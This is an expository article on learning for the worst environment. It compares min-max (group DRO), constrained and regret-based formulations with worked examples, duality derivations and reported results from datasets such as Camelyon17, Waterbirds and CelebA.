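# Learning for the worst environment as a constrained problem: minimising a regulariser under a loss limit in every domain

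## What does it mean to learn for the worst environment?

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples with correct answers so that it can predict the answers for new inputs. The examples often come from several sources, such as slides from different hospitals for a tumour detector, photographs from many cameras for a wildlife classifier, or reviews by thousands of users for a program that rates reviews. Ordinary training pools the examples and seeks the model with the smallest average error. That model can still fail on one source, and if the source supplies few examples, the failure barely changes the average. Learning for the worst environment means choosing a model by its result on the source where it does worst.

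### Environments, losses and risks

An environment (or domain) is one source or condition of data, with its own probability distribution over inputs x and labels y, the correct answers. A model f turns an input into a prediction f(x), and a loss function ℓ measures how wrong the prediction is as a number that is zero or larger. The simplest loss for a classifier is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Training needs a smoother loss, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) uses two standard ones: the square loss, ½(ŷ − y)², where ŷ is the prediction, and the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−ŷy)), for labels of −1 and +1.

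The risk of a model in environment e is its expected loss under that environment's distribution:

R_e(f) = E_e[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is simply the error rate. Nobody has the distribution itself, only a sample from it, so in practice the average loss over the sample (the empirical risk) stands in for the expectation. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the pooled data. If π_e is the share of the data that comes from environment e, then the quantity behind ERM, as *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) writes it, is

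R(f) = Σ_e π_e R_e(f)

The worst-case risk is the largest of the R_e(f). Some invented numbers show how far apart the average and the maximum can be.

| | Share of data | Error rate, model A | Error rate, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 60% | 4% | 8% |
| Hospital 2 | 35% | 6% | 8% |
| Hospital 3 | 5% | 40% | 10% |
| Average over the data | | 6.5% | 8.1% |
| Worst hospital | | 40% | 10% |

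ERM picks model A, which is wrong in two out of five cases at hospital 3. The worst-case criterion picks model B, even though it makes more errors than model A at the two large hospitals.

The shares π_e are often an accident of data collection. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of clinical records, where the size of a patient group reflects how often doctors ordered a given combination of tests, a habit that can change. If hospital 3 supplied half of the patients and the other two a quarter each, model A's average error would rise to 22.5% and model B's would be 9%. The worst-case risk is an upper bound on the average risk under any such change in proportions, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. The bound is tight, since putting all the weight on the worst environment reaches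 it. Minimising the worst expected loss over a set of distributions is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), and in group DRO the set is a finite list of groups.

### The case of the five hospitals

The same pattern occurs in real data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten datasets with natural changes between training and test data. On one of them, a standard classifier trained to recognise toxic online comments was 92.2% accurate on average, but 56.0% accurate on the demographic group where it did worst. Every group in the test data also appeared in the training data.

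In their tumour dataset, Camelyon17-WILDS, the model fails in an environment that was absent from its training data. The inputs are small square images cut from 50 slides of lymph-node tissue, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals, and the label records whether the centre of the image contains any tumour. Koh and colleagues trained networks by ERM on three of the hospitals. Accuracy was 93.2% on other images from those hospitals' slides, 84.9% at a fourth hospital, and 70.3% at the fifth, which they had picked because its images looked the most distinctive. The accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points over ten training runs that differed only in their random seed.

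The low accuracy on the fifth hospital's images came mostly from the lack of training images from that hospital, not from the images being harder to judge. When Koh and colleagues moved one of the hospital's ten slides into the training data and tested on the other nine, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The main visible difference between the hospitals is staining, the dyeing of the tissue before it goes under the microscope.

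Recent work finds the same drop. Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, retrained the same kind of network without using either outside hospital to choose the final version. They report about 97% accuracy at the training hospitals, 78.7% at the fourth hospital and 67.3% at the fifth. Siddique, Siddique and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Field for Histopathology*, trained a different convolutional network as a baseline for their own method and tested it on patients who were not in its training data. Its accuracy was 91.0% at the training hospitals, 58.9% at the fourth and 67.6% at the fifth. At the fourth hospital, it recognised 92.6% of the healthy images but only 25.3% of those with tumour. Half of the images at each outside hospital contain tumour, so guessing would score 50%.

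In those results, Koh's and Vadlamani's networks do worst on the fifth hospital, while Siddique's does worst on the fourth. Because the worst environment depends on the model, a training method for the worst case cannot identify that environment once at the start and then simply give it more weight.

The problem persists in large pretrained networks too. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) examined ten publicly available models. All ten models' internal representations of images strongly reflected the medical centre the images came from, and errors in classifying cancer type could be traced to images of other classes from the same centre.

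For the comment classifier, the maximum is over groups that all appear in the training data, whereas for the tumour detector it is over every hospital that might use the detector, including those absent from the training data. Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, define this second problem, domain generalisation, as minimising the worst-case risk over all environments when data exist for only some of them. It is impossible without some assumption about how the unseen environments resemble the seen ones.

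### Two ways for environments to differ

A joint distribution of inputs and labels splits into two factors, the distribution of the inputs and the distribution of the label given the input:

P_e(x, y) = P_e(x) · P_e(y | x)

Robey and colleagues call it covariate shift when the environments differ in P_e(x), and concept shift when they differ in P_e(y | x). Their example of covariate shift is staining, where a hospital's dyes and lighting change the colours of the image but not whether the cells are cancerous. Their example of concept shift is ColoredMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which the relationship between a digit's colour and its label varies between environments. Suppose 80% of red digits are 5 or higher in one environment, but only 20% are in another. A model that relies on colour will then do well in one environment and badly in the other, even though the digits look the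 same in both.

This distinction affects whether a single model can do best in every environment. Under pure covariate shift, the right answer to a given input is the same everywhere, so a flexible enough model can in principle be the best possible in all environments at once. With the square loss, that model predicts the average label for each input. A model with few parameters may still have to favour some inputs over others. Under concept shift, the same input can have different right answers in different environments. If nothing in the input reveals the environment, improving the prediction for one environment can make it worse for another. Hospitals may well differ in both respects, since their patients differ in age, background and severity of illness as well as in the dye on their slides.

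### Two problems

One way to protect the worst environment is to minimise its risk directly. This is the min-max form:

minimise over f: max_e R_e(f)

The other way is to decide beforehand how much loss is tolerable in each environment, and to spend the remaining freedom on something else. This is the constrained form:

minimise over f: Ω(f), subject to R_e(f) ≤ τ_e for every e

The threshold τ_e is the largest risk allowed in environment e, and Ω is the regulariser, for instance the size of the model's parameters or its distance from an existing model. If every environment has the same threshold τ, the two forms are closely related, because the largest risk is at most τ exactly when every risk is at most τ.

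A regulariser is useful in practice because many models can satisfy limits on training loss alone. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) observed in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that a network with enough parameters can fit its training data perfectly, so that its average and worst-group training losses are both practically zero. Group DRO then can't reduce the loss much further, although the network may still do poorly on new examples from some groups. Stronger regularisation raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on their tasks.

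The loss limit need not be the same in every domain. Konti and colleagues prove that when two groups come from the same population and one has extra tests on record, the lowest achievable loss for that group is no higher than for the other, provided the model can ignore the extra tests. A single limit could therefore be impossible to meet for the group with fewer tests and looser than necessary for the other.

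The objective in constrained learning need not be a regulariser. In the general form that *AL-CoLe* (2025) uses, the objective is a risk, and each constraint limits another risk under its own data distribution. *Minimax and Neyman-Pearson Meta-Learning for Outlier Languages* (2021) treats languages as the environments and considers minimising the expected risk while keeping the risk in each language of a chosen set below a threshold.

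### Convexity, multipliers and the dual

Optimisation theory has a standard way of handling constraints, and it needs a handful of terms.

A function g is convex if the straight line between two points of its graph never runs below the graph. For any points u and v and any t between 0 and 1,

g(t·u + (1−t)·v) ≤ t·g(u) + (1−t)·g(v)

In a convex problem, such as finding the bottom of a bowl, any local minimum is also a global one, so a method that keeps going downhill cannot get stuck at a minimum that isn't the lowest. The maximum of several convex functions is also convex, so if the loss in each environment is convex, the loss in the worst environment is too. With neural networks, however, the learning problem is generally not convex, as *Everywhere Learning* (2026) notes.

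A constraint is a condition that a solution must meet, here R_e(f) − τ_e ≤ 0. A model that meets all the constraints is feasible. The Lagrangian turns the constraints into prices, adding each excess over a threshold to the objective with a weight:

L(f, λ) = Ω(f) + Σ_e λ_e (R_e(f) − τ_e)

The weight λ_e ≥ 0 is the multiplier of environment e. If the threshold is 0.2, the risk 0.3 and the multiplier 5, the environment adds 5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.5 to the Lagrangian. At a risk of 0.1, it would subtract 0.5. Training methods adjust the multipliers during training. *Minimax and Neyman-Pearson Meta-Learning* increases a multiplier while the risk is above its threshold and decreases it while the risk is below.

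Now fix a model and let an opponent choose the multipliers so as to make the Lagrangian as large as possible. If the model breaks a limit, the opponent can raise that multiplier forever and the value is infinite. If the model is feasible, the opponent can do no better than set every multiplier to zero wherever there is room to spare, and the value is Ω(f). The constrained problem is therefore the same as minimising over f the maximum over λ of L(f, λ). The dual problem reverses the order. For each λ one first finds the smallest value of the Lagrangian over all models, feasible or not, and then looks for the λ that makes this smallest value largest:

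d(λ) = min over f of L(f, λ), and D = max over λ ≥ 0 of d(λ)

Let P be the optimal value of the constrained problem, that is, the smallest Ω(f) among feasible models. Then D never exceeds P, a fact known as weak duality. The proof takes two lines. For every feasible f and every λ ≥ 0,

d(λ) ≤ L(f, λ) = Ω(f) + Σ_e λ_e (R_e(f) − τ_e) ≤ Ω(f),

and since this holds for all such pairs, the largest d(λ) is at most the smallest Ω(f), so D ≤ P.

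The left inequality holds because d(λ) is a minimum over all models, and the right one holds because each term of the sum is the product of a nonnegative number and a nonpositive one. Neither step requires convexity, so the bound also holds for neural networks. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) gives the same inequality as the reason for maximising the dual function. Any choice of multipliers gives a lower bound on the regulariser of every feasible model. The difference P − D is the duality gap, and it is zero only under further conditions.

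The last term concerns how fast a function can change. A function h has Lipschitz constant K if

|h(u) − h(v)| ≤ K · |u − v| for all u and v

The logistic loss has constant 1 in the prediction, so moving the prediction by 0.1 moves the loss by at most 0.1. The square loss has no such constant over all predictions, because it gets steeper the further the prediction is from the label. If predictions and labels stay between 0 and 4, the constant is 4.

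### A running example

The smallest case with all the ingredients has one parameter, w, and two environments:

R_1(w) = (w − 1)², R_2(w) = (w − 3)², Ω(w) = w²/2

Suppose a model predicts the same number w for every input. The labels are always 1 in environment 1 and always 3 in environment 2, and the loss is the square loss without the factor ½. If the inputs have the same distribution in both environments, this is pure concept shift. No w can bring both risks to zero. At w = 1 the risks are 0 and 4, and at w = 3 they are 4 and 0. The regulariser pulls w towards 0, which is on environment 1's side.

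The ERM solution depends on the share of data from each environment. If 90% of the data come from environment 1, the average loss is smallest at w = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. The risk there is 0.04 in environment 1 and 3.24 in environment 2, which gives a weighted average of 0.36.

The min-max form asks for the w that minimises the larger of (w − 1)² and (w − 3)². The constrained form asks for the smallest w²/2 with (w − 1)² ≤ τ_1 and (w − 3)² ≤ τ_2, and its Lagrangian is

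L(w, λ) = w²/2 + λ_1((w − 1)² − τ_1) + λ_2((w − 3)² − τ_2)

All three functions of w are convex.

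## Is minimising the worst loss the same as bounding every loss?

Both problems place a common limit on every environment's risk, but they set it differently. Minimising the worst loss lowers the limit until no model can meet a lower one. The constrained form fixes the limit beforehand and minimises the regulariser among the models that meet it.

### A maximum as a list of limits

The maximum in the min-max form can have a kink where the worst environment changes, which is awkward for many solvers. An extra variable t removes it:

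minimise over f and t: t, subject to R_e(f) ≤ t for every e

This is called the epigraph form, after the epigraph of a function, which is the set of points on or above its graph. For a fixed model f, the limits allow any t greater than or equal to max_e R_e(f), so the smallest allowed t is the worst-case risk of f. Choosing f to minimise that risk is the min-max problem again.

*Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) uses the epigraph form to adapt random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. A tree divides the inputs into regions and predicts one number in each. Freni and colleagues keep the regions that ordinary training finds and recompute the numbers by solving the epigraph problem, which is convex for the square loss. They simulated three environments in which the same inputs led to different labels. The largest mean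 squared error in any environment fell from 24.9 for an ordinary forest to 16.8, close to the 16.6 possible with full knowledge of the distributions. The error over the pooled data rose from 12.8 to 13.7.

Let τ* be the best worst-case risk that any model reaches:

τ* = min over f of max_e R_e(f)

Suppose every environment has the same threshold τ in the constrained form, and let τ* be the smallest achievable worst-case risk. If τ is below τ*, every model breaks at least one limit, so the problem has no solution. If τ equals τ*, the feasible models are exactly the min-max solutions, and the constrained form picks the one with the smallest regulariser Ω. If τ is above τ*, more models are feasible, so the smallest attainable Ω falls or stays the same, but the worst-case risk may be as high as τ.

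In the running example, the worst-case risk is (w − 3)² to the left of w = 2 and (w − 1)² to the right of it. It is smallest at w = 2, so τ* = 1.

| Threshold τ | w allowed by environment 1 | w allowed by environment 2 | w allowed by both | Solution | Ω = w²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 to 1.71 | 2.29 to 3.71 | none | none | |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 2 to 4 | only 2 | w = 2 | 2 |
| 2.25 | −0.5 to 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | w = 1.5 | 1.125 |
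| 9 | −2 to 4 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 4 | w = 0 | 0 |

Raising the threshold τ from 1 to 2.25 cuts the regulariser by almost half. Environment 2's risk rises from 1 to 2.25, while environment 1's risk falls to 0.25. Between τ = 1 and τ = 9, the solution is w = 3 − √τ. Above 9, the limits have no effect, because w = 0 satisfies them and no other w has a smaller regulariser.

In this example only one model is optimal at τ*, so the regulariser has no effect there. With larger models, several solutions are often optimal, and the regulariser determines which one is selected. Freni and colleagues point out that a region of a tree may contain no data from the worst environment. The predicted value in that region can then change without affecting the maximum loss, as long as no other environment becomes the worst. They start their solver from the ordinary forest's values, which in practice keeps the predictions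 in such regions close to those values. A constrained form with the distance from the ordinary forest as Ω would make this closeness an explicit objective instead of a result of where the solver starts.

Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues (2025) go further in *Feasible Learning* and drop the objective. They limit the loss on each training example, rather than the average loss in each environment, and accept any model that meets all the limits. The training algorithm then determines which feasible model is returned. They also note that the threshold is hard to choose, because it may be impossible to meet if it is tight and may guarantee nothing useful if it is loose.

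When the limits cannot all be met, they loosen each one by its own amount and keep the sum of the squared amounts as small as possible. In the running example with two environments and τ = 0.5, this raises both limits by 0.5 and returns w = 2, which matches the min-max solution because the example is symmetric. Loosening every limit by the same amount u, and keeping u as small as possible, would always return a min-max solution when the original limits cannot all be met, because this is the epigraph form with t = τ + u.

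### Three places for the regulariser

Write M(f) for the worst-case risk, max_e R_e(f). A designer who wants both M and Ω to be small can minimise a weighted sum of them, or put a limit on either one and minimise the other. These options have names from the study of inverse problems, where the task is to recover something unseen, such as the inside of a body, from noisy measurements. Lorenz and Worliczek (2012), in *Necessary conditions for variational regularization schemes*, trace them to the Russian school of mathematics and compare them for a general measure of misfit. With M as the misfit they are:

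| Name | Problem | Number to choose | Value that gives w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tikhonov | minimise M(f) + αΩ(f) | weight α | α = 2 |
| Ivanov | minimise M(f) subject to Ω(f) ≤ ρ | cap ρ on the regulariser | ρ = 1.125 |
| Morozov | minimise Ω(f) subject to M(f) ≤ τ | cap τ on the loss | τ = 2.25 |

The constrained form with a common threshold is Morozov's problem for the worst-case risk. Any model f that minimises the weighted sum M + αΩ also solves this problem for some threshold. A model with a smaller Ω and no larger M would have a smaller weighted sum than f, so no such model exists. Therefore f has the smallest regulariser among all models whose worst-case risk is at most M(f).

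The opposite direction needs convexity, because without it the weighted sum can miss some solutions of the constrained problem. Suppose that Ω and all the risks are convex, that the constrained problem has a solution f*, and that some model has a risk strictly below τ in every environment. Convex optimisation theory then gives multipliers λ_e for which f* minimises the Lagrangian. The multiplier is zero in every environment whose risk at f* is below τ. Suppose the sum of the multipliers, Λ, is positive. Then at least one environment has a risk of exactly τ at f*, so M(f*) = τ.

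The multipliers divided by Λ are weights that sum to 1. Since a weighted average of the risks cannot exceed the largest of them, every model f satisfies

M(f) + Ω(f)/Λ ≥ Σ_e (λ_e/Λ) R_e(f) + Ω(f)/Λ = τ + L(f, λ)/Λ

The right-hand side is smallest at f*, where L(f*, λ) = Ω(f*) because every term λ_e(R_e(f*) − τ) is zero. Hence

M(f) + Ω(f)/Λ ≥ τ + Ω(f*)/Λ = M(f*) + Ω(f*)/Λ

So f* also minimises the worst-case risk plus Ω/Λ. If Ω is strictly convex, as w²/2 is, the weighted sum has only one minimiser and the two problems have the same solution. At τ = 2.25 in the running example, Λ is 0.5, so the weight on Ω is 2. To the left of w = 2, the weighted sum is (w − 3)² + w², which is smallest at w = 1.5, the solution of the constrained problem.

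The Ivanov form offers a practical way to solve the Morozov form. Let v(ρ) be the smallest worst-case risk among models with Ω at most ρ. In the running example, v(ρ) = (3 − √(2ρ))² for ρ between 0 and 2. Finding the smallest regulariser with a worst-case risk of at most 2.25 then means finding the smallest ρ with v(ρ) = 2.25, which is 1.125. *Level-set methods for convex optimization* (Aravkin, Burke and colleagues, 2016) uses this approach for problems with a cap on the loss. It computes v approximately at each ρ and chooses the next ρ by a version of Newton's method or the secant method. The search relies on the cap ρ being active, meaning that the solution's regulariser equals ρ. *A perturbation view of level-set methods for convex optimization* (2020) shows that the exchange between the two forms can fail when the cap is inactive. In the running example, v stays at 1 for every ρ above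 2, so a cap of ρ = 5 returns w = 2 with a regulariser of only 2.

Although the three forms can reach the same models in convex problems, Aravkin and colleagues call them "far from equivalent from a modeling perspective". Unlike the weight α, a cap on the loss has a direct meaning, and it lets a designer compare two regularisers at the same quality of fit. In the running example, the kink in the maximum means that every α from just above 0 to 1 gives w = 2, and only a larger α moves the solution. The weight is also hard to guess. When Sagawa and colleagues added a squared-norm penalty to the worst-group loss, the default weight for their image network was 0.0001, but the stronger regularisation that helped their worst groups used a weight of 1.0 for classifying birds and 0.1 for classifying celebrities' hair colour. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026) still use a weighted sum in *Learning the Robustness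 Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, where they add a squared-norm penalty to a softened version of the worst-group loss.

Lorenz and Worliczek advise capping the loss when one knows in advance how noisy the data are, and capping the regulariser when one knows how large the true solution can be. The Morozov form requires the misfit to stay within the noise level δ, and *Data-driven Morozov regularization of inverse problems* (2023) counts it as an advantage that no further parameter has to be set. A measuring instrument may come with a known error, but the noise in a hospital's labels is usually unknown and may differ between hospitals.

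### When one environment is noisier

Suppose the labels in environment 2 no longer all equal 3 but scatter around 3 with a variance of 3. The risk becomes

R_2(w) = (w − 3)² + 3

The extra 3 is irreducible, since no choice of w can lower it. It also carries no information about w, because w = 3 is still the best prediction in environment 2. Yet it moves the min-max solution, which lies where the two risks are equal:

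(w − 1)² = (w − 3)² + 3, so 4w = 11 and w = 2.75

Both risks are now 3.06. In environment 1 all of that is avoidable loss, up from 1 before the noise, while in environment 2 only 0.06 is avoidable. A noise variance of s moves the solution to w = 2 + s/4 for s up to 4, where it reaches w = 3 and environment 1 no longer has any influence. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the same danger for group DRO, where one very noisy distribution can dominate the maximum and training then largely ignores the others.

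A common threshold in the constrained form has the same problem. No w can now meet a threshold τ below 3.06 in every environment, although the loss in environment 1 could be far lower. Separate thresholds of 2.25 and 5.25 give w = 1.5, just as the common threshold of 2.25 did without noise.

The constant is a general property of the square loss. Let h_e(x) be the average label for input x in environment e. Then

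R_e(f) = E_e[(f(x) − h_e(x))²] + E_e[variance of y given x]

Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, stress that the second term doesn't depend on the model but can differ between environments. With one environment the term is harmless, because minimising the loss still brings the model as close as possible to the average label. With several environments, it can determine which one has the highest loss. They argue that the worst case should be defined by the first term, the distance from the average label.

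### Measuring each environment against its own best loss

Let R_e* be the smallest risk that any model of the chosen class reaches in environment e. The regret, or excess risk, of a model is what it loses beyond that:

regret_e(f) = R_e(f) − R_e*

In the noisy example, R_1* = 0 and R_2* = 3. The regrets are (w − 1)² and (w − 3)², and minimising the larger one gives w = 2 again. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose this criterion in place of the worst-case risk. In epigraph form it reads

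minimise over f and t: t, subject to R_e(f) ≤ R_e* + t for every e

Minimax regret thus gives each environment its own threshold, equal to its best loss plus a common margin. In the example, the smallest possible margin is 1, which gives thresholds of 1 and 4. Freni and colleagues use minimax regret in their forests. Switching from risk to regret only adds a constant to each threshold and leaves the problem as easy to solve as before.

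Agarwal and Zhang illustrate the difference with two distributions of a single number. One always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. A learner must predict either 0.3 or 0.6, and its loss is the squared error.

| | Risk, constant source | Risk, coin | Largest risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Predict 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

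The worst-case risk favours 0.6, which saves 0.03 on the coin at a cost of 0.21 on the constant source. Regret favours 0.3.

They also prove that low regret generalises from a sample to the distributions it was drawn from. If labels have the same mean but different variances across distributions, their guarantee bounds the regret-trained model's loss in each distribution by that distribution's own variance plus a sampling error. The corresponding bound for DRO contains the largest variance among the distributions. These are only upper bounds, and with unlimited data both methods would find the common mean in this case. The noise seriously harms DRO when the best prediction also differs between environments, as in the running example.

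Freni and colleagues prove that a limit on regret in every environment also holds for mixtures of the environments. The best loss on a mixture is at least the weighted average of the separate best losses, because the same model must be used in every environment. The regret on the mixture is therefore at most the weighted average of the separate regrets, which is at most the largest of them.

Regret can also lead to a bad choice, as an example from Agarwal and Zhang shows. One model has risks of 0.5 and 0.9 in two environments, and another has risks of slightly above 0.5 and 0.4. The best attainable risks are 0 and 0.4, so the first model has a regret of 0.5 in both environments, while the second has a regret slightly above 0.5 in the first and none in the second. Minimising the worst-case regret selects the first model, which accepts a risk of 0.9 in the second environment to avoid a tiny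 increase in the first. Minimising the worst-case risk selects the second model, which Agarwal and Zhang call arguably the right choice. Regret also leaves out the error that no model could avoid, but a patient at a hospital with poor slides bears that error too. The constrained form can accommodate both concerns, because a designer can set each τ_e to the best loss plus a margin or to an absolute ceiling, whichever is lower, provided that some model meets all the limits.

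Agarwal and Zhang also describe separate limits in their reading of invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for a predictor that is optimal in every environment at once. On one interpretation, they write, the method minimises the risk on the pooled data while keeping the regret in each environment to at most ε. This is the constrained form with thresholds R_e* + ε and the pooled risk in place of the regulariser.

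Limits may also differ because of the amount of data, but having less data can either loosen or tighten a limit. Agarwal and Zhang divide each regret by a factor that is larger for distributions about which the sample contains less information. This loosens the limits for those distributions and keeps their sampling error from weakening the guarantees for the rest. Sagawa and colleagues instead add C/√n_g to the training loss of a group with n_g examples, where C is a constant to be tuned. In epigraph form, the limit on the group's training loss becomes t − C/√n_g, which is tighter for small groups. They do this because training loss understates test loss more for small groups. Even with a strong penalty, the smallest group's accuracy on the bird photographs was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group.

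### The best loss is itself an estimate

Nobody knows R_e* in advance. The obvious way to estimate it is to train a separate model on each environment and record its loss, but this takes a lot of computation when there are many environments. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm repeatedly trains a model on reweighted data and then shifts weight towards the distributions with the highest regret. The computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of distributions.

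Zhang and colleagues found a more efficient procedure for convex problems. The simplest version trains one model per environment, estimates each model's loss on fresh data, and then solves the min-max problem with these estimates subtracted from the corresponding losses. With m environments and T samples from each at every stage, the error shrinks in proportion to √(log m / T), which is nearly the best possible rate. Another version trains the separate models and the shared model side by side, so it can give a usable answer at any time. Early on, the separate models are poor, so the estimated best losses are too high, but they prove that this bias fades fast enough to leave the rate almost unchanged.

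If each estimate is off by at most δ, every model's estimated largest regret is also off by at most δ, so the chosen model's true largest regret exceeds the smallest possible value by at most 2δ. In the noisy example, if the estimate for environment 2 is 2 instead of 3, the solution moves from w = 2 to w = 2.25 and the largest regret rises from 1 to 1.56.

Whether the estimate of R_e* is too high or too low depends on how it is made. A model trained on few examples usually does worse on fresh data than the best possible model, so its loss there overstates R_e* and makes the limit too loose. Its training loss tends to understate R_e* and make the limit too tight. If a large network fits all its training data perfectly, every estimated best loss is zero, and the estimated regret is just the ordinary loss, with no correction for noise.

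Hastings and colleagues avoid estimating the best loss. For the square loss, they let an opponent search for a function g that predicts the model's remaining errors, and they minimise over f the largest value, over environments and functions g, of

E_e[ 2(y − f(x)) g(x) − g(x)² ]

If the opponent can choose any function, its best choice is g = h_e − f, and the value is the mean squared distance between the model and the average label. The opponent cannot predict pure noise, so the variance of the labels does not affect the value. In environment 2 of the example, the best g is the constant 3 − w and the value is (3 − w)². In principle each environment needs its own opponent, so the amount of training still grows with the number of environments. For neural networks, Hastings and colleagues simplified the objective to avoid much of this training, and on the celebrity photographs their method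 ran faster than minimax regret with comparable performance.

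## What should be minimised once every loss is bounded?

A large network can meet tight loss limits in many ways, and the regulariser determines which of the feasible models is selected. These models may agree on the training data but make different predictions in a new environment, so choosing a regulariser is in effect guessing which kind of model will still perform well there.

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give an example with two features. Suppose an input consists of a shape s and a colour c, each coded as +1 or −1. The label always equals s. The colour equals s in 90% of cases in one environment and in 80% in another. A classifier predicts the sign of

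w_s·s + w_c·c

As long as w_s is larger than |w_c|, the shape determines the sign of the score and the error rate is zero in both environments. Limits on the error rate therefore cannot distinguish the weights (1, 0) from (1, 0.5). The two classifiers can give different labels in a new environment with stronger colours than the training data. At s = 1 and c = −3, the weights (1, 0) give a score of 1, while (1, 0.5) give −0.5 and the wrong label.

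### The norm of the parameters

The most common regulariser is the squared norm, the sum of the squared parameters. In the example, we can replace the error rate with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·score), and set the loss threshold to zero in both environments. The hinge loss is zero only if the score has the right sign and a size of at least 1. Colour matches shape in some training examples and clashes with it in others, so the parameters must satisfy both w_s + w_c ≥ 1 and w_s − w_c ≥ 1. The solution with the smallest norm is (w_s, w_c) = (1, 0), so the classifier ignores colour.

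Without the clashing examples, only the condition w_s + w_c ≥ 1 remains, and the solution is (0.5, 0.5). If the data also record colour on a larger scale, as ±2, the condition becomes w_s + 2w_c ≥ 1 and the solution is (0.2, 0.4). A positive example with a clashing colour then gets a score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Minimising the norm therefore makes the classifier rely heavily on features with large values, whether or not their relationship to the label is stable. Ahuja and colleagues also warn that the classifier with the largest margin, which here is the one with the smallest norm, solves their example but not the problem in general.

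The group DRO experiments by Sagawa and colleagues showed in 2019 how much the norm can matter in real networks. They used three datasets in which a shortcut works for most training examples:

- Waterbirds combines photographs of birds with backgrounds of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land.
- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond from dark hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.
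- MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never", so a network can learn to rely on them. The smallest group, with 1,521 of 206,175 pairs, has a negation but no contradiction: the second sentence follows from the first.

Each combination of label and shortcut forms a group, so each image dataset has four groups and the sentence dataset has six. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks, ResNet50 for images and BERT for text, with either ERM or group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with high loss during training. The table shows the accuracy on new examples from the worst group.

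| Dataset and regularisation | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong norm penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong norm penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

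With standard settings, both methods classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. Their worst-group test accuracies were about the same on two of the datasets, but on Waterbirds group DRO's was 17 points higher, even without extra regularisation.

A strong penalty prevents the network from fitting every group perfectly, so fitting one group better can mean fitting another worse. On Waterbirds, such a penalty reduced ERM's worst-group training accuracy to 35.7%, while group DRO's stayed at 97.5%. The penalty also reduced ERM's worst-group test accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%. Group DRO's gain came from combining a strong regulariser with an objective that accounts for every group's loss, as the constrained form also does.

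The norm was not the right regulariser for every dataset. On MultiNLI, a stronger norm penalty gave similar or worse results for the worst group. Only early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data, helped. On Waterbirds, adding the term C/√n_g for small groups raised the penalised network's worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered its average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, the term raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.1 points.

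Rebalancing the training data can also provide part of the benefit without a worst-case objective. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks on equal numbers of examples from every group and tuned the regularisation for each method. Rebalancing reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds and 83.3% on that of CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, below both ERM (66.4%) and group DRO (77.7%).

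### Why the thresholds must stay above zero

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* why group DRO needs a regulariser that prevents a perfect fit. They study all methods that repeatedly take a step to reduce a weighted average of the training losses, where the weights may change from step to step. These methods include group DRO and ERM, which gives every loss the same weight.

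Their argument is simplest for a linear model f(x) = θ·x with more parameters than examples, linearly independent inputs and the square loss. With weights q_i and step size η, one training step is

θ_new = θ − η Σ_i q_i (θ·x_i − y_i) x_i

The weights change how much of each input x_i each step adds, but the total change from the starting point θ_0 is always a combination of the inputs. Exactly one such combination fits all the labels, so every method in the class that reaches zero training loss ends at the same model, whatever weights it used.

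The constrained form also returns the ERM solution θ* if the loss limit is zero in every environment and the regulariser is the squared distance from the starting point, Ω(θ) = ‖θ − θ_0‖². The feasible models are then those that fit every training example exactly. The closest of them to θ_0 differs from it by a linear combination of the inputs, because any movement at right angles to the inputs adds distance without changing a prediction on the training data.

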